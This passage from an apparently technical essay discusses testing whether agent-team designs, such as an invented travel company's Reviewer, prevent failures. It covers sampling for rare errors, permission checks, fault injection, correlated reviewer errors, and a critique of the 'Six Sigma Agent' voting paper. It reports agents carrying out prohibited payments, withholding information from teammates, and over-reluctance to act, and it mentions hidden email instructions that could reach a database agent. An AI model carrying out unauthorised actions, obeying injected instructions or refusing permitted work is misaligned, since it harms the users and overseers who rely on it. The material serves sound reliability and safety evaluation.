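They used templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 variants that differed in names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. In one template about coloured balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method uses this pattern in four steps:

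1. Draw variants at random and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Raise the probability of drawing the values that appeared in the failures, and repeat this for several rounds.
3. Mix in some ordinary random draws, so that no variant becomes impossible to select.
4. Estimate the failure rate, giving each failure a weight of *P* / *Q*, where *P* is the variant's original probability and *Q* its probability under the new sampling.

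The weights correct for the oversampling. If oversampling makes a variant ten times as likely to appear, each failure on it counts as one tenth of a failure.

The method needed 156 times fewer trials than random sampling for an equally precise estimate in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most gains were between about 1 and 17 times, and some templates showed no benefit. The method also distinguished between models that would score equally well on ordinary benchmarks. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of variants and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

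The method works best when failures are concentrated and repeatable. Each answer in this study was a majority vote over several attempts, which removed many random errors, and the gains usually grew with the number of votes. The models were small, and every problem had a known answer a program could check. Agents that take many steps in a changing environment may fail less predictably. A team and a single agent may also fail on different inputs, so researchers comparing them should learn a sampling distribution for each, or use one that covers both.

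The method also requires some failures. When a model made no errors on a template in a million samples, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reported the ordinary exact upper bound on the error rate, which was 0.00053% at the 99% confidence level.

Oversampling one kind of request without finding a failure can even weaken the bound on the overall failure rate. In the invented example, suppose that 5% of the requests that could lead to an unauthorised change involve one unusual fare, which the developers suspect causes most of the problems. They test 150 requests with that fare and 150 others, and find no failures. Each group's failure rate is then below about 2%. The developers learn more about the unusual fare than they would from a random sample, but the others make up 95% of real requests, so the overall rate could still be about 1.9%. Testing 300 randomly drawn requests without a failure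 would have limited it to 1%.

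## Showing that a design prevents a failure

The travel company's developers can find out whether the Reviewer prevents unauthorised changes by running the same team of agents with the Reviewer switched on and switched off. A prevention claim needs four things:

1. A named failure, defined so that a script or a human coder can recognise it.
2. A mechanism, meaning the part of the design that should stop the failure, and how it does so.
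3. Cases in which the system does fail without the mechanism.
4. A lower failure rate when only the mechanism is switched on, with the same model, prompts, tools and budget.

The right test depends on whether the design prevents the failure by construction or by instruction. Prevention by construction means making an action impossible, for example by withholding a permission, while prevention by instruction means asking a model not to do something, or to object when another agent does it.

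### Prevention by construction

An agent whose database account can't cancel bookings will not cancel one, whatever it writes. A message format can work the same way, like the planning form with no field for a final answer in Yang and colleagues' study. Developers can check most of this with ordinary software tests, without running the agents. They should verify the following:

- **Enforcement outside the model.** The server itself must refuse the action. Leaving a tool out of a prompt is not enough if the server would still accept the call.
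- **Every account.** A tester should send the forbidden request directly from each agent's account and confirm that it fails.
- **Other routes to the same result.** A general database query, or cancelling and rebooking, may have the same effect as the forbidden change.
- **Other agents.** A Planner without the permission can still ask an Executor that has it.
- **The rule and its data.** A check that reads an outdated fare table will allow changes that it should refuse.

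Even a perfect permission check leaves some failures possible. For example, the agent may book the wrong flight for a customer who is entitled to a new one.

In one *EpiSEM-Bench* task, a user asks for a payment of $42,800, but the approver's limit is $30,000. The payment tool doesn't block the transfer, so that the benchmark tests the agent's own decision. Across 300 such tasks, with all the relevant facts available, the ten models carried out the prohibited action in 3% to 77% of cases. A tool that compared the amount with the limit would have refused this payment whichever model requested it.

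The right baseline for a team of agents with a permission check is a single agent with the same check. If the single agent also makes no unauthorised changes, the comparison is evidence that the check prevents them, but not that using a team does.

Separate agents can still help if they allow narrower permissions. For example, a single agent that reads customers' emails and updates a database needs permission to do both. If the jobs are split, the agent that reads emails might have no access to the database, so an instruction hidden in an email can't trigger a change directly. But the database agent acts on messages from the email agent, so testers have to check whether a hidden instruction can get through in a message.

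### Prevention by instruction

A prompt that tells a Reviewer to object to unauthorised changes may cover only the cases its author had in mind. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned the failures in three safety benchmarks into short rules containing "MUST" or "MUST NOT". They chose rules that removed the unsafe behaviour on the benchmark's own cases when added to an agent's prompt. They then had a language model write new cases for the same tools. With all the rules in place, the agents still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases.

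That percentage doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the generator looked for situations likely to go wrong. The main experiments also used small, old models such as GPT-4o mini. But they show that instructions can fix every failure in the cases used to write them and still miss many other failures. Developers should therefore write a Reviewer's instructions using one set of cases and test them on another.

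### Inserting errors on purpose

If a failure is rare, waiting for it to happen takes many runs. Fault injection inserts errors deliberately and records what the system does with them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes its origins in tests that imitated hardware faults in processors and memory, and its later use on networks of software services. In a team of agents, a tester can change the Executor's draft just before the Reviewer reads it, for example by replacing a permitted booking change with a forbidden one. Four measurements are needed:

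| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of inserted errors that the Reviewer rejects |
| Correction | Share of inserted errors that the team repairs |
| False alarms | Share of correct drafts that the Reviewer rejects |
| Final harm | Share of all cases that end in the named failure |

Measuring false alarms requires drafts without errors. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark with a suitable design. Its 275 runs cover ten types of fault and a no-fault control, and it pairs faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input.

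A high detection rate can hide a poor reviewer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared a model that reviewed its own answers with a reviewer from another model family:

| Result | Self-review | Reviewer from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that led to a repair | 15% | 43% |
| Rejections that changed nothing | 41% | 14% |
| Rejections per useful repair | 6.6 | 2.3 |

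Self-review detected more errors than the other reviewer, but only the other reviewer significantly improved accuracy. Self-review caught many errors because it rejected many answers, including 18 (35%) of those that were already correct. The model that wrote the answers changed only three of those 18, and all three became wrong. A model that followed the reviewer's advice more often might have made more correct answers wrong.

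Agents may also detect an error without acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The agents detected the error in a third of these runs but never removed the faulty state. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the sample includes only failed runs, and a team that noticed and repaired its error would often have succeeded. Fault injection avoids this bias because the tester chooses the cases before knowing how they end.

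For an unauthorised change, rejection may be enough, since a blocked change does no harm even if nobody repairs the draft. Suppose that a share *f* of drafts contain the failure and the Reviewer stops a share *s* of these. Suppose also that it rejects a share *a* of the correct drafts, and that a share *h* of those rejections lead to a revised draft that contains the failure. The final failure rate is then

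*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)*ah*.

If *f* is 4%, *s* is 80%, *a* is 10% and *h* is 2%, the first term is 0.8% and the second is about 0.2%. A test that used only drafts with inserted errors would miss the second term.

The inserted errors also have to resemble real ones. Errors inserted by a person may be more obvious than the Executor's own, so testers should also replay drafts containing mistakes the Executor actually made.

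### Where the error enters

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into six team designs that answered multi-hop questions, using three Qwen models. They compared each run with a matching run that had no inserted error. When the error was in material that all the agents received, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

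Part of the larger drop occurs because false evidence makes a question harder for each agent on its own, not because errors spread between agents. But the drop still shows how a test that only puts a mistake in one agent's message can overstate a team's resilience. The team might cope well with that mistake and then fail when all its agents read the same wrong fare table.

A team's structure can also affect how well it tolerates faulty agents. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made some agents' responses faulty. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchical structure, in which one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Huang and colleagues also let agents challenge each other's outputs and added an inspector to correct messages, which recovered up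 to 96.4% of the errors. These errors were introduced artificially, and an inspector may do worse on mistakes that it would have made itself.

### Reviewers that share the writer's errors

Suppose the Executor drafts an unauthorised change on 4% of opportunities. If the Reviewer misses 20% of these changes, they get past both agents on 0.8% of opportunities. This calculation works only if the 20% is the miss rate on the Executor's own errors. When both agents use the same model, an ambiguous fare rule that misled the Executor may also mislead the Reviewer. If the Reviewer misses 70% of the Executor's errors, unauthorised changes get through on 2.8% of opportunities, even if the Reviewer catches 80% of the errors that a tester plants.

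The difference also affects the size of the test. If the two versions of the team, with and without the Reviewer, handle separate sets of requests, each needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

opportunities for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂. A fall from 4% to 0.8% takes about 355 opportunities per version, but a fall from 4% to 2.8% takes about 3,600.

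Several measurements suggest that models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), analyses more than 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard, HELM, both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

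Shared errors limit voting as well as review. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges from seven families that amounted to about two independent votes.

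Using a different model as the reviewer may help somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the overlap between the problems found by two reviews. The overlap was 52.2% when the same model did both reviews and 37% to 46% when different models did them. These figures cover only problems that were found, so they don't directly measure how often both reviews missed the same problem.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested reviewers on real errors made by models. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, made up of wrong and correct implementations of the same requests by the same authors. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three strict reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The reviewers told the wrong and correct versions apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

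Youden's *J* is the share of wrong code a reviewer rejects minus the share of correct code it rejects. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that ignores the code. None of the ten reviewers scored above 0.15. This result applies to reviewers given the same information as these ten, and a reviewer that could check the assumptions behind the code might do better.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

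Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version rarely fails and the failures are independent, a majority will almost never fail together.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked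 would not greatly reduce such shared failures.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stress that it examined one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. It did not show that voting is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Five agent systems, running 23 models, wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many versions had made the same mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

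Ron and colleagues also had every possible group of three versions vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. One version with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single-version average, and the other 47 averaged 173. Almost a third of the groups still failed, each on about 416 inputs on average. Voting therefore worked well against an unusual faulty version, but not against a fault that many versions shared.

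### The "Six Sigma Agent"

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim a much larger benefit from voting. Their system splits work into small actions, has several agents carry out each one, and picks the answer with the most votes. Using agents that are wrong 5% of the time and up to 13 votes, they report 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the "Six Sigma" quality standard in manufacturing.

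The calculation assumes the agents' errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed and temperature. Those settings vary the wording and reasoning, but the agents still share their training and read the same ambiguous document. The paper gives an error correlation of 0.42 for one model and about 0.08 for models from different families. At a correlation of 0.42, when one agent is wrong, a second is wrong 45% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

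Patel and colleagues give a formula for correlated errors. If *p* is one agent's error rate, *ρ* the correlation and *P* the error rate of the vote under independence, the system's error rate is at most

(1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρp*.

With *ρ* = 0.08 and *p* = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the reported rate, and extra votes do not reduce it. The paper's conclusion that 11 votes could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 comes from an algebra mistake. With 11 votes, the error rate is 5.8 per million even if the votes are independent, so the formula allows no correlation. With 13 votes, it allows a correlation of only about 0.00005.

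The figure of 3.4 also appears to be calculated rather than measured. The appendix derives it from the binomial formula for independent errors, but that formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 votes. The paper doesn't state how many actions the system processed. Supporting a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would take nearly 900,000 independent actions without an error.

The rule for adding votes creates another problem. The system starts with five votes and, by its stated threshold, adds more only if fewer than 60% agree, so three matching wrong answers would be accepted immediately. Even if errors were independent, at least three of the five agents would be wrong about 1,160 times per million, although their wrong answers would not always match. Voting may still improve on a single agent, but the paper doesn't show that the system reaches the Six Sigma standard. Patel and colleagues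 acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share.

### Finding which part failed

Reading traces is often a poor way to find the cause of a failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which automated methods identified the decisive step about 15% of the time in 10-step traces, and almost never in traces approaching 100 steps. Changing one part of the system and observing the result gives stronger evidence.

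Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used this approach to separate unwillingness to help from inability to do the task. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. Sending information cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A group could still score badly either because its agents didn't answer requests or because they didn't make the right requests and submit finished tasks. The researchers therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time. These scores are percentages of what perfect play achieved:

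| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |

For o3, automating the requests didn't help, but automating the replies raised the score to nearly the maximum. Its agents could do the rest of the task, and their main problem was that they didn't send what others needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. Explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models limited by competence, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

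The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Its score fell by two thirds when the software made the requests, although its agents had answered 94.6% of requests in ordinary runs. The software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, which may have changed how the agents responded. An intervention can therefore cause some of the failure it is meant to locate. Removing a Reviewer carries a similar risk if the Executor's prompt mentions a later review, so that prompt should stay the same in both versions.

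### Testing every case in a limited set

A tester can sometimes try every case instead of a sample. Each of the 300 tasks in *EpiSEM-Bench* has between two and seven facts that determine whether an action is allowed. The benchmark hides combinations of these facts, starting with the smallest, until the agent carries out a prohibited action or no combinations remain. A task with seven facts has 2⁷ = 128 combinations, including the one that hides nothing. GPT-6-Luna had no failures on 235 of the 300 tasks, and Qwen3-14B had none on 6.

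The procedure tests every combination for those 235 tasks, but it relies on one recorded run of each, and the agent may act differently next time. If the agent fails on one combination in 5% of runs, a single run will miss the failure 95% of the time. GPT-6-Luna also completed only 51% of the permitted actions when it had all the facts, so some of its safety may come from a general reluctance to act.

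Exhaustive testing can show more when a design prevents a failure by construction. A permission check written in ordinary code always gives the same result for the same input and data, so testing each combination in a set once shows how the check will behave on that set.

### Operating experience

A company may argue that its team of agents has handled thousands of real requests without an incident. This is useful evidence because real customers produce cases that testers would not think of. It can also support a modest claim, such as a failure rate below 0.1% after 3,000 independent opportunities without a failure.

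Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that a record of running without failure can't support claims much stronger than the record itself. Without other evidence about its failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of doing so for the same time again. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, then after *n* opportunities without a failure, the chance that the next *n* will also have none is (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1), which is about one half. Under that assumption, a team that has handled 10,000 risky requests safely has only about a 50% chance of handling the next 10,000 safely.

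Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no statistical test can establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They add that using several versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because experiments can't confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

Operating experience also doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same requests, or how many failures nobody reported. The company could send a random share of requests to a single agent and hold both systems' proposed changes for staff to approve, so that the comparison doesn't put customers at risk.

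### The test for the invented Reviewer

The travel company's developers assume for planning that 4% of the Executor's drafts for risky requests contain an unauthorised change. They save each run when the Executor finishes its first draft, then continue it in two ways on separate copies of the bookings database. One continuation carries out the draft, and the other sends it to the Reviewer, which can approve it or send it back as usual.

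Since both continuations start from the same draft, the developers can use McNemar's exact test. If the Reviewer cuts the rate to 0.8% and causes no new failures, about 250 opportunities give an 80% chance of a significant result. They choose 360 to allow for some new failures.

| Invented example: item | Decision before the test |
|---|---|
| Failure | An unauthorised booking change, found by the developers' existing script |
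| Mechanism | The Reviewer's power to reject a draft before the Executor carries it out |
| Cases | 360 new requests that could lead to the failure, one per customer |
| Main comparison | The same drafts with and without the Reviewer |
| Inserted errors | 100 drafts with a planted unauthorised change, and the 100 correct drafts from which the developers made them |
| Natural errors | All earlier drafts in which the Executor itself proposed an unauthorised change, reported separately |
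| Other versions | A Reviewer on a different model; a fare-rule check in the database with no Reviewer; a single agent behind the same check |
| Also reported | Detection, correction, false alarms, legitimate requests completed and exhausted budgets |

The last row would reveal whether the Reviewer merely replaces unauthorised changes with other failures. The developers also agree on how they will interpret the results:

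- If the drafts cause no unauthorised changes without the Reviewer, the test gives no evidence that the Reviewer prevents them.
- If the rate is significantly lower with the Reviewer, they may claim that it reduces unauthorised changes. They will use the word "prevents" only if none occur with the Reviewer, and they will report the upper bound, which would be about 0.8%.
- If the database check alone does at least as well, they will credit the check and give the single agent the same protection.
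- If the Reviewer catches most planted errors but misses most of the Executor's own, they will not use its score on the planted errors to estimate how well it protects real customers.
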